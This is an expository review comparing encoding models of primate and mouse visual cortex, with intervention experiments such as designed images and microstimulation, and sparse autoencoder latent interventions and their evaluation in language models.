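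Scientists usually want to know what general type of system the brain is, since no candidate model is likely to match it in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore used twelve convolutional networks and fourteen transformers to predict three target networks that weren't among them. The average scores of the two types didn't differ significantly for 3 layers of VGG13, 6 of ResNet34 and 1 of a large transformer. The averages differed for most other layers, but networks of the same type varied so much that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which ones they compared.

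AlexNet predicted the real neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better. By that standard, the macaque's visual cortex is as similar to AlexNet as another AlexNet is, which is hard to believe. Han and colleagues suspect that prediction scores may not be able to reveal much more about how a system is built.

Their other results are more encouraging. A second common measure, centered kernel alignment, compares two systems by the similarities each assigns to pairs of images. It ranked the right architecture first for every target they tried, by a clear margin when they included all of a layer's units. Realistic images also identified the right network better than textures and noise did, although the texture set was much smaller. Brain-Score uses textures and noise to compare models of V1 and V2.

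### Moving the score while the outputs stay almost the same

Han and colleagues showed that networks with different designs can earn similar scores. Huang and colleagues asked how far the score of a single network can move while its outputs stay almost the same. They started from trained weights $\theta_0$ and measured how far the outputs $f$ drift when the weights change to $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

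For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the drift is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. In a large network, $H$ is close to zero along many directions, so moving the weights along them has little effect on the output. The method takes a small step in such directions, corrects any drift with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeats. It can also favour steps that raise or lower a chosen quantity, here a simplified version of the neural prediction score.

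Huang and colleagues applied this to the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a transformer with 86 million parameters. They steered one copy down and another up. The official score for inferior temporal cortex was 0.618 for the first and 0.719 for the second, although the network's choice of label stayed the same on at least 94% of images. The scores of seven different architectures in the same analysis spanned only 0.074. The scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed with steering.

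The gap between the two copies was 0.10 on the sites and images used for steering, but only 0.039 on sites and images not used for it. The smaller gap is still about half the 0.074 range across architectures. The seven scores in that range are about 0.012 apart on average, so a gap of 0.039 could reorder several of them.

This makes it harder to attribute a small difference in score to architecture or training method. If one architecture scores 0.03 higher than another, the difference may come from which of many nearly equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. But the experiment doesn't show that the score is insensitive to mechanism. The steering changed the network's internal activations, and perhaps the steps by which it classifies images, so a defender of Brain-Score could reply that the higher-scoring copy is internally more like inferior temporal cortex. Han and colleagues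 provide stronger evidence against inferring mechanism from score, because they knew the right architecture and the score sometimes favoured a wrong one.

### Language models and brain recordings

Studies of language have a similar problem with correlated properties, and their data also unfold in time. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this result on three sets of recordings. The original analysis had shuffled the data before dividing them into training and test sets. Neighbouring moments in a text or a brain recording tend to be similar, so after shuffling, a model can do well on a test item because it was trained on the items on either side. When Hadidi and colleagues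 held out continuous stretches instead and used a standard penalised regression, the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction was no longer robust.

They also tested a much simpler model that used only the position of words and the rate at which they arrived. It did as well as GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2, on two of the three datasets. When they added static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, the simple model accounted for over 80% of the neural variance that GPT2-XL explained. That leaves less than a fifth of this variance for GPT2-XL's use of context to explain, and its use of context is the main reason to compare it with a brain that is understanding sentences. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also reports that the brain correlations of models that read only from left to right depended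 strongly on explicit information about word position.

The criticism of shuffling applies to only part of the field. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that had shuffled their data, only one of which clearly reported it. A public review of their preprint, in *Open reviews* (2025), accepts the criticism but limits it to "a particular thread of papers".

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter tests to recordings of people following films, a podcast and stories. A language model's features had to predict held-out responses better than a simple baseline and better than the best of several controls, such as random features of the same size or the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 414 comparisons passed, and neither did any of 146 combined evaluations, which added requirements such as reproducing the pattern of similarity between one brain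 recording and another. The method did detect a signal that Jia had planted in simulated data, so it wasn't bound to fail. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation, so the result shows little about recordings that language models predict well. Also, when scores are noisy, the best of several controls will often score high by luck.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) reported a milder result a month later with the same three datasets: 67 of 432 comparisons met a criterion for prediction alone. The two papers aren't independent evidence, and their different results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how the analysis is set up. Hadidi and colleagues' point about simple predictors is better supported.

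### The case for prediction

A mechanistic account of V4 that can't predict how V4 responds to new pictures is wrong or incomplete, even if its parts are plausible. So researchers can use prediction to rule out theories, even if they can't use it to confirm one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend encoding models on similar grounds. An encoding model of a sensory area goes from stimulus to response, as the brain does, so a researcher can build a theory of the computation into it and compare it with rivals. They think that one model's success constrains theory only weakly, and that progress comes from testing many models.

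The history of the field also favours prediction. Deep networks predicted V4 much better than earlier interpretable hand-built models, such as the Fourier power model. Biological realism alone hasn't improved prediction. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) reports that spiking networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of neurons, often predict neural responses worse than ordinary networks do. In V1, however, the three best models in the comparison by Han and colleagues were networks that build in known properties of V1 neurons, so there at least, knowledge of the mechanism improved prediction.

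Networks that perform better at their tasks also tend to match the brain better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 AI models with fMRI recordings of people viewing photographs. Performance correlated with similarity to the brain at 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Better models also tend to be larger and to have more training data, so the correlation can't show why they match the brain better. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to model text, and these models did worse on other language tasks. This gives some reason to think that whatever predicts brain activity also matters for the model's performance on those tasks. But because the experiment changed the artificial network and not the brain, it can't show what the corresponding activity does in the brain.

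The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2024) that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. A network that masters a hard task the brain also performs is therefore likely to do it in a similar way. They call this the contravariance principle. On their view, such a network can help explain why a brain area is as it is, because it shows what the task requires. Han and colleagues set a more concrete standard. They consider a model false as an account of the neural circuit if it needs wiring or biophysics that the brain lacks, even if it predicts responses well.

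Huang and colleagues trained networks to sort images into varying numbers of classes and estimated what fraction of weight changes leave the outputs almost unaffected. The fraction shrank as the number of classes rose, as the contravariance principle would suggest, but it grew with network size and stayed large even for the smallest network on the hardest task. In another experiment, they changed a transformer's weights by 1.3%, which lowered its image recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point but left its internal representations less similar to the original's than an untrained network's were. Harder tasks may reduce the number of different networks that can perform them, but a great many could still perform image recognition.

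Feather and colleagues try to repair the criterion itself. They point out that researchers usually compare a model with a noise ceiling computed within one animal, though even another animal's brain would typically fall short of that ceiling. Their NeuroAI Turing Test uses the other brain as the standard. Given a measure $\mathcal{M}$ of the distance between two sets of responses, the researcher collects the distances between animals and the distances between the model and each animal:

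$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

where $X_i$ stands for the responses of animal $i$ and $X_m$ for those of the model. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also match its behaviour, by the same standard.

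By this standard, models of inferior temporal cortex reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common benchmarks. Feather and colleagues consider the most widely used benchmark nearly exhausted. It uses the same recordings as Brain-Score's measure for that area. In primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models remain far below the similarity between animals. The test is therefore useful for finding where models still fall short.

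A pass is harder to interpret. With three animals and a symmetric measure, there are only three distances in each set, and a two-sided permutation test on six numbers can't produce a p-value below 0.1. No model could therefore fail that part of the test at the usual 5% level, and the result would depend only on the comparison of average distances. The test also has the same weaknesses as its measure. If linear regression can't distinguish a recurrent network from a feedforward one, a model can match the animals by that measure and still have the wrong connections.

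Han and colleagues suggest looking for stimuli to which rival designs should respond differently. In a network with only local connections, distant parts of an image can't affect each other at an early stage, but in a densely connected one they can. An experimenter could show two distant parts separately and then together to check whether a neuron's response to one depends on the other. Passing this kind of prediction test would be much more informative about mechanism than a high average score on photographs. Han and colleagues still expect that researchers will have to check a model's architecture directly against the brain's anatomy, with little help from prediction scores.

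## What do experiments that alter neural activity add?

Besides predicting neural responses, neuroscientists alter neural activity and measure what follows. They now use encoding models to plan some of these experiments. In one approach, they use the model to design a picture that should drive a neuron to a chosen level of activity, then show it to the animal. In the other, they change the neurons' activity directly, with electric current, light or a drug, and measure the animal's behaviour.

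A designed picture acts on a neuron through the eye and changes the activity of many other neurons at the same time. If the animal then behaves differently, any of the affected neurons could be responsible. Direct stimulation changes neural activity while the picture stays the same, so a change in behaviour must come from the stimulation. Direct stimulation is therefore closer to switching off a latent in a language model.

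### Pictures designed to drive a neuron

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a model of V4 neurons to control those neurons. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that they matched five to 40 neurons at a time to units in an artificial network by comparing responses to the same images. They then used the network to create images that should push a chosen neuron far beyond its usual activity. The images didn't look like any natural object, but the neurons were about 40% more active, on average, in response to them than to natural images. The team also tried the harder task of exciting one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and succeeded for most of the neurons they tested.

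The model was about 54% accurate in predicting responses to the synthetic images, against nearly 90% for natural ones. One reason for such a gap is that the synthetic images are unlike the training images. Another is that a search for the image with the highest predicted response favours images for which the model's prediction happens to be too high, whereas a random set of held-out photographs has no such bias. Images designed this way are therefore a harder test of prediction than held-out photographs, even for the same neuron.

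Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, examined this gap neuron by neuron in V4 recordings from three macaques. Their natural-style images showed computer-rendered objects on photographic backgrounds. With a readout from ResNet50, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was above 0.6 at 85% of recording sites for these images, but at only 38% for the synthetic ones. It was below 0.4 at 40% of sites for the synthetic images and at no site for the natural-style ones.

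When Ren and Bashivan fitted the readout to the synthetic images instead, it predicted responses to other synthetic images better but had almost no success with the natural-style ones. The network's features could describe the neurons fairly well on either kind of image, but only with weights fitted to that kind. Among the 38 networks in the study, those trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image were often better at predicting neurons' responses to synthetic images, while those that recognised objects better in unfamiliar kinds of picture were not reliably so.

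Designed images can also reveal things about a neuron that a fixed set of photographs would miss. In mouse V1, researchers use a procedure called an inception loop. On the first day they record responses to thousands of natural images, overnight they train a network on the responses and use it to design new images, and over the following days they show these images to the same neurons. In 2019, the method's developers compared each neuron's designed image with the best striped patch they could find, because V1 neurons were thought to prefer striped patches. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the designed image, 93 of them significantly so.

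The same laboratory has since used the loop to test how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding to it. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) designed 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible, while keeping the predicted response to each at or above 85% of the response to the neuron's single best image. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the measured response was 75% of the response to the best image. Control images that differed from the best image by the same amount, but in random ways, produced much weaker responses. For many neurons, the 20 images had a common structure in which one part of the neuron's visual field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture.

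Ding and colleagues also ran 41 million natural image patches through the model. Only 0.006% of them reached the 85% level, so a random set of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of including one. An ordinary held-out score therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a model is right about the images the neuron responds to most strongly.

A digital twin is a model accurate enough to stand in for the recorded neurons. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one for mouse visual cortex. They trained its central part on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. After fitting to 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to video, the model predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median normalized correlation above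 0.55, despite never having been trained on such patches. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. The twin also predicted some anatomical facts, such as a neuron's cell type, so a model fitted only to responses can capture some information about the underlying circuit.

Experiments on the twin can test far more images than a recording session allows. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening over a million images per neuron this way. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions rest heavily on predicted responses, and defends them partly by citing earlier studies that confirmed such predictions in animals. Those studies are reasonable support, but the V4 results show that a model can do well on ordinary images and much worse on the extreme ones that a search finds.

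*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, presents experiments with designed images as a step from correlation towards causal evidence. They do provide causal evidence of an image's effect on a neuron, because the experimenter chose the image. The review also suggests using such images to control activity in one region and so establish its effect on another. That inference is much weaker, because the image can affect the second region by other routes. Even an image that keeps a neuron's neighbours quiet does so only for the neighbours that the experimenter is recording. These experiments are a good test of how the input affects the response, but they don't test how the response affects the output.

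### Changing the neurons themselves

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested the link from neural response to behavior. Monkeys watched a field of dots, some of which moved together, and reported the direction of motion. On some trials, the experimenters passed a weak current into a group of neurons that preferred one direction. The monkeys chose that direction more often on those trials, even though the dots were no different. The feature model held that these neurons represented motion in that direction, and the monkeys' choices shifted as the model implied.

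An electrical current excites whatever lies near the electrode, so electrical stimulation suits areas where neighbouring neurons have similar preferences. Holographic optogenetics allows finer control. Experimenters genetically alter neurons so that light activates them, then shape a laser beam to hit chosen cells. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues used holographic optogenetics in mice that had learned to tell apart two orientations of stripes. Activating cells that preferred one orientation led the mice to respond as if they had seen it. The stimulation also activated many other cells with similar preferences, so the targeted cells weren't acting alone.

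People can report what stimulation is like. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of an epilepsy patient with electrodes over the visual cortex. Stimulating a face-selective region made the patient see illusory faces on whatever they were looking at, and stimulating colour-selective sites made them see rainbows. Animals can't describe what they see, but the paper also describes a partial substitute from Shahbazi and colleagues, who generated images that animals confused with having their inferior temporal cortex stimulated by light. Such an image shows roughly what visual input the stimulation resembles to the animal.

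All of these results support the effect claim, that changing the response changes the output in the expected way. Silencing neurons comes closer to supporting the use claim, because it removes activity the animal would normally have. When experimenters silenced different patches of inferior temporal cortex, monkeys had trouble with different object discriminations. The pattern of errors depended on how well the neurons in each patch had distinguished the objects. The neurons' responses therefore predicted the effect of silencing them, as someone who uses a response model to explain behaviour would hope.

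### Can a model predict what stimulation will do?

An ordinary encoding model can't predict the behavioural effect of stimulation. It predicts only neural responses, and it can't represent current spreading through tissue because its units have no positions.

Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, added the missing parts. They used a network whose units each have a place on a flat sheet, and trained it both to categorise images and to give nearby units similar responses. They then wrote rules that convert an intervention into a change in activity on the sheet. For electrical stimulation, the change at distance $d$ from the electrode is

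$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\; r_{\max})\, e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

where $f$ is the number of pulses per second and $\gamma$ converts pulses into firing. Mehrer and colleagues, who adopted the rule, set the baseline $r_{\text{base}}$ to 30 spikes per second and the maximum $r_{\max}$ to 200. The distance $\lambda$ grows with the current $I$, so a stronger current reaches further. At distance $\lambda$ the change is about 37% of its size at the electrode. The altered activity then determines the network's choice in the task.

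Schrimpf and colleagues tested the model on five results from four studies of monkeys. Experimenters silenced parts of inferior temporal cortex with a drug or light, or stimulated them electrically, while the animals judged faces or objects. The model reproduced all five results, while a version with randomly placed units reproduced one. The rules for simulating the interventions were fitted only to measurements of how such interventions affect neurons, not to behaviour. The test was fairly lenient, though, because the model only had to reproduce each study's main qualitative finding, and the findings were already known.

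Mehrer and colleagues made their predictions before the experiment. They recorded responses in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques to 4,000 generated images and chose topographic networks that predicted these responses well. They then slid a simulated electrode grid over each network's sheet until its responses best matched those of the real grid, which gave each real electrode a counterpart in the network.

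For each candidate electrode, the experimenters generated a sequence of seven images, from one that should suppress activity at the electrode's site to one that should excite it. The monkey saw one of the seven images and then picked whichever end of the sequence looked more like it. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters stimulated the site through the electrode. Stimulation was expected to make the monkey favour one end of the sequence, and the network predicted the size of this effect at each site.

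In the first experiment, predicted and measured shifts correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. Sites where the network predicted a larger effect tended to have one, although the network overestimated the effects. Averaged over sites, stimulation did not shift choices significantly. In the second experiment, which used more closely spaced sites in one monkey, choices shifted in the intended direction on average (p = 0.043), but there was no evidence that the network could predict which sites would have larger effects. The published paper doesn't give that correlation, but the preprint, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), reports it as 0.09.

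The second experiment had only nine sites, so its correlation of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.61 to 0.71. This result neither contradicts nor supports the first experiment, whose intervals were also wide (0.20 to 0.89 and 0.16 to 0.85). Mehrer and colleagues attribute the weaker result to deteriorating electrodes. That may be right, but they can't check because they have since removed the implants from both animals. They also didn't test whether random sites and images would have shifted behaviour just as much. The study is probably best read as showing that stimulation can be used to score an encoding model, with first results that are promising but weakly supported.

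As a control, they trained a matching network without the spatial objective. It predicted the recorded responses in one monkey about as well as the topographic networks did, explaining up to 27% of the variance, so held-out prediction gave no reason to prefer the topographic design. But in the benchmarks of Schrimpf and colleagues, the placement of units made the difference between five successes and one. The intervention test therefore adds information, but the gain is narrow. Simulated current in a randomly arranged network hits units with unrelated preferences, so the network would probably fail however well its units matched individual neurons.

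Failures are also hard to interpret, because a wrong prediction could come from the encoding model, the match between electrodes and units, the rule for how current spreads, or the step from activity to choice. Some researchers simulate the physical steps in more detail. *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections unifies spontaneous, visually and optogenetically driven V1 dynamics* describes a large model of V1 that includes how light spreads through tissue and how the light-sensitive protein reacts. It compares stimulation patterns that follow the cortex's map of preferred orientations with equivalent patterns that ignore the map. This is a useful control, because if both had the same effect, the effect couldn't depend on which orientations the stimulated cells preferred.

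Standard benchmarks could also include stimulation. The NeuroAI Turing Test compares a model with animals under the same conditions, and Feather and colleagues leave the choice of conditions open. One condition could be a trial with stimulation, if the model can simulate it.

### Experimental access to brains and to artificial networks

Much of the uncertainty in these results arises because experimenters can reach only a small part of the brain. V4 has millions of neurons, and Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo modelled at most 40 at a time. Mehrer and colleagues stimulated through one electrode at a time, and had to use electrodes that were far apart to avoid damaging tissue. In the monkey that took part in both experiments, they tested 13 sites in the first and 9 in the second.

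The activity that stimulation produces is also unlike anything the brain does by itself. In their experiments, the current came in 300 pulses per second for a fifth of a second and drove neighbouring cells together, whatever each was doing at the time. The team tried to reduce the mismatch by favouring image sequences that steadily raised or lowered a site's response, so that the images and the current would change its activity in similar ways. But they had no recordings made during stimulation, so they couldn't check what the current did, including whether it silenced some cells or excited distant ones. Either effect would mean that the rule for the current's spread was wrong.

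An animal may choose differently when it sees the same picture again, because its attention drifts and it gets tired. An experimenter can't see what the monkey would have chosen on the same trial without the current, and has to compare averages over many trials with and without it. The artificial network in the study, however, always gave the same answer to the same input, so Mehrer and colleagues averaged over 30 image sequences for each site to get something like a monkey's graded choices.

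This repeatability is a great advantage for someone studying a language model. They can read every activation, set any of them to an exact value, leave the rest alone, and run the same text again. In the Turkey example, one run with the top-ranked latent and one without it were enough to measure a change of 0.004 in the probability of "Turkish". To detect an equally small change in a choice that a monkey makes about 35% of the time, an experimenter would need more than 200,000 trials in each condition, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change.

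Even with exact control, a researcher can also set a language model's activations to values that no text would produce. Complete access doesn't amount to an explanation either. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map alone was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Still, a researcher who gets a puzzling result from an artificial network can repeat the intervention exactly, inspect everything downstream, and try another within minutes, whereas Mehrer and colleagues had no way to run a third experiment after their first two disagreed.

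## How is a latent changed, and how is the effect on outputs measured?

To change a latent, a researcher interrupts a language model partway through a text, alters one number and lets the model finish. With the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt as far as the layer that the SAE covers, and record the activation $h$ at each token (a word or piece of a word).
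2. Pass each $h$ through the SAE's encoder to get the latents' activations $z$.
3. Choose a latent $j$ and a new value $v$ for its activation $z_j$, leaving the other latents as they are.
4. Add the resulting change, $(v - z_j)d_j$, to $h$, and put the result back into the model in place of $h$.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual.
6. Compare the probabilities for the next token with those from an unaltered run.

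The researcher also has to decide at which tokens to intervene. Guo and colleagues ablated latents at every token except the first, but steered only at the last token.

The main interventions differ in what they add to $h$:

| Intervention | Altered activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h' = h - z_j d_j$ |
| Mean ablation | $h' = h + (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Interchange | $h' = h + (z_j(x') - z_j)\,d_j$ |
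| Steering | $h' = h + \alpha\, d_j$ |

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the latent's average activation over a set of texts, $z_j(x')$ is its activation on another text $x'$, and $\alpha$ is a strength the researcher chooses.

Zero ablation does nothing where a latent is already zero, as nearly all latents are at any one token. Steering works at any token, but it can push the activation further along $d_j$ than any text would. Mean ablation removes only what distinguishes this prompt from the others in the set, so information they all share remains. Interchange gives the latent a value it takes on another real text, but the other latents keep their values from the original text.

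### Keeping the reconstruction error

Step 4 adds a change to the original activation. A researcher could instead decode the altered latents $z'$ and put that reconstruction, $b + Dz'$, into the model. This would discard the reconstruction error $e$ as well as changing the latent, and the measured effect would combine the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the version that keeps the error:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

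Suppose an activation $h$ has two numbers, and the dictionary has two latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and no constant offset. The activation is $(2.7, 0.7)$ and the latents' values are 2 and 1. The reconstruction is $2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$, which leaves an error of $(0.1, -0.1)$. The output score is $h_1 - h_2$, which is 2.0 before any intervention.

Ablating the first latent while keeping the error gives $(0.7, 0.7)$, which has a score of 0, a fall of 2.0. The same ablation with the error dropped gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has a score of −0.2, a fall of 2.2. The extra 0.2 comes from dropping the error, not from ablating the latent. A null edit, which puts the reconstruction into the model without changing any latent, would also lower the score by 0.2, because the reconstruction $(2.6, 0.8)$ has a score of 1.8.

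The error in this example makes up less than 0.3% of the activation's squared length, but dropping it still overstates the latent's effect by a tenth. Real errors are usually much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report errors of 1–15% of the variance for their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

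### Measuring the size of an effect

The simplest measure is the change in the log-probability of one token. In the Turkey example, ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the log-probability of "Turkish" by about 0.14. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed that log-probability, even though it altered the activation vector four times as much. A large edit can therefore have a small effect if the later layers barely respond to its direction.

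If two answers compete, researchers often use the difference between their log-probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Marks and colleagues, for example, subtract the log-probability of "is" from that of "are" after "The teacher" or "The teachers". To detect changes to any token at all, a researcher can compare the whole distribution before the intervention, $p$, with the one after it, $p'$:

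$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's output distributions with and without the change to the latent, and is zero only if the two are identical. It picks up effects that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show which tokens became more likely.

Almost any edit to an activation changes the output a little, so the effect of ablating a latent needs to be compared with the effect of ablating a control. In their study of latents that fire on a single word, Cho and colleagues compared each latent with a random latent from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own. The significant drops in 178 of 208 layers are relative to these controls, so they don't merely reflect the size of the edit.

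Most of the drops were small. For latents that fire on common nouns, about half of the total, ablation lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, this reduces the odds of the noun by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41%. Cho and colleagues call these latents "causally necessary", but their test shows only that the latents contribute to the word's logit. A model could still produce a word nearly every time after its odds fell by 6%.

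The effect also depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter, depending on the dictionary. Early ablations caused more disruption in later layers, so a researcher who measured only the word's final logit would miss most of what an early latent does.

Cho and colleagues also read the word's rank directly from the altered layer, to see whether other latents still encoded the word. The 96–98% recovery reported for one family of SAEs comes from Llama-type models, while the lower figures come mostly from Gemma models, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference. The comparison is cleaner within Gemma-3-1B, where only the dictionary changed and recovery was 91% with one family of SAEs and 68% with another.

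A measured effect of zero can result from a mistake in the experiment. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested interventions in a toy network whose true features were known. It matched latents to features by the angle between their directions, ignoring the sign, so a latent could match a feature while pointing the opposite way. In one such case, the latent did affect the feature, but steering it in the wrong direction pushed the output below zero. The network's final step sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

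When two interventions are compared, one may have a larger effect just because it is stronger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied this with pairs of sentences, one calling for "is" and the other for "are". They replaced the values of a group of 12 latents in Llama-3.1-8B with those from the other sentence, first using values computed by the SAE's own encoder. They then repeated the swap with values computed by another method, which used the same dictionary and reconstructed the activations at least as well.

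With the encoder's values, the model switched to the other sentence's verb on 175 of 304 inputs. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the second intervention to change the activations by the same total amount, the model no longer switched on 11 of those inputs but switched on one new one. When they scaled it to produce the same KL divergence, every decision matched. Whether the two sets of values have the same effect therefore depends on how the interventions' strengths are matched. Matching the KL divergence makes agreement more likely from the start because it uses the model's outputs on the input being tested, including the probabilities of "is" and "are", so Zhang and colleagues use it only to diagnose the disagreement that remains.

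### Checking for the predicted effect

A feature model should predict which way the output will change. Suppose someone claims that a latent carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They can write this as a small causal model in which the subject determines a variable $V$, "singular" or "plural", and $V$ determines the verb. If they take the latent's value from "The keys near the cabinet" and insert it while the network processes "The key near the cabinet", the network should output "are".

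*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory of such comparisons, including a score called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set $P$ of text pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{j \leftarrow x'}(x) = H_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)\right]$$

where $N_{j \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's answer on text $x$ after latent $j$ takes its value from $x'$, and $H_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the causal model's answer after the same exchange. The bracket counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 100% means that the causal model predicted the result of every interchange. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score as its measure of faithfulness.

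The result depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If both subjects are singular, the causal model predicts "is" with or without the interchange, so a latent with no effect will pass. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects and random pairing, such a latent would score 50% in a network that always picks the right verb. In the extreme case, *Causal Abstraction* notes, exchanging values between a text and itself turns IIA into ordinary accuracy. The informative pairs are therefore those for which the causal model predicts a change. It predicts one for every pair in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the verb switched in 175 of 304 cases (58%). The 12 latents clearly influence the choice of verb, but exchanging them often isn't enough to reverse it.

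A concept may also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends IIA to this case. The method rotates the activation into new coordinates, exchanges some of those coordinates between two texts, and rotates the result back. Researchers can train the rotation to make these exchanges produce the outputs that the causal model predicts, so they need to score it on pairs of texts they didn't train on.

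The same latent may affect different words in different texts. A latent for grammatical number, for example, might raise the logit of "is" in one sentence and of "has" in another. A researcher who tracked only "is" would miss the effect in the second sentence, even though the latent's role would be the same in both. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes repeating an intervention in many contexts, recording the change in all the logits each time, and comparing these patterns of change.

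### Effects on other outputs

An intervention can produce the predicted change and also change things it should not. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure both effects. It contains cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

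Suppose that a researcher thinks certain latents carry a city's continent. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher gives these latents the values they take on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same change while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". The cause score is the proportion of interchanges that change the target attribute to the other city's value. The isolation score is the proportion that leave the other attributes as they were, averaged over those attributes. RAVEL combines them as

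$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The benchmark holds out data in two ways. One test covers cities and other entities that were not used to choose the latents, and the other covers new wordings of the questions.

In Llama2-7B, the SAE scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new wordings. The best method scored 60.1% and 65.6%. It learned a set of directions by training directly on interchange interventions, with an objective that rewarded making the intended change and no other changes. Replacing the entire activation scored about 40% on both tests.

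The average of the cause and isolation scores can mislead when reported alone. If a model answers every question correctly, an intervention that does nothing has an isolation score of 100% and a cause score near zero, so its average is about 50%. An SAE score of 48.6% therefore doesn't show that the SAE is halfway to success.

The comparison also disadvantaged the SAE. Huang, Wu and colleagues chose its latents with a classifier that predicted the attribute from the latents' activations, not by testing how the latents affected the output. They also put the altered reconstruction into the model without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, so the SAE's score includes the damage from that error. The other methods used rotations, which are exactly reversible.

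A method may fail to isolate an attribute because of the language model itself. None of the five methods trained on attribute labels or interventions could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. If the model uses the same internal directions for both attributes in a pair, no choice of latents could change one without changing the other.

### Necessity and sufficiency

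If changing the values of a group of latents changes the answer, the group is sufficient to produce that change in that setting. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that the group is *the* mechanism, because other parts of the network might produce the same change. To show that the group is necessary, a researcher must specify what else stays fixed and show that the original answer would have been different without the group.

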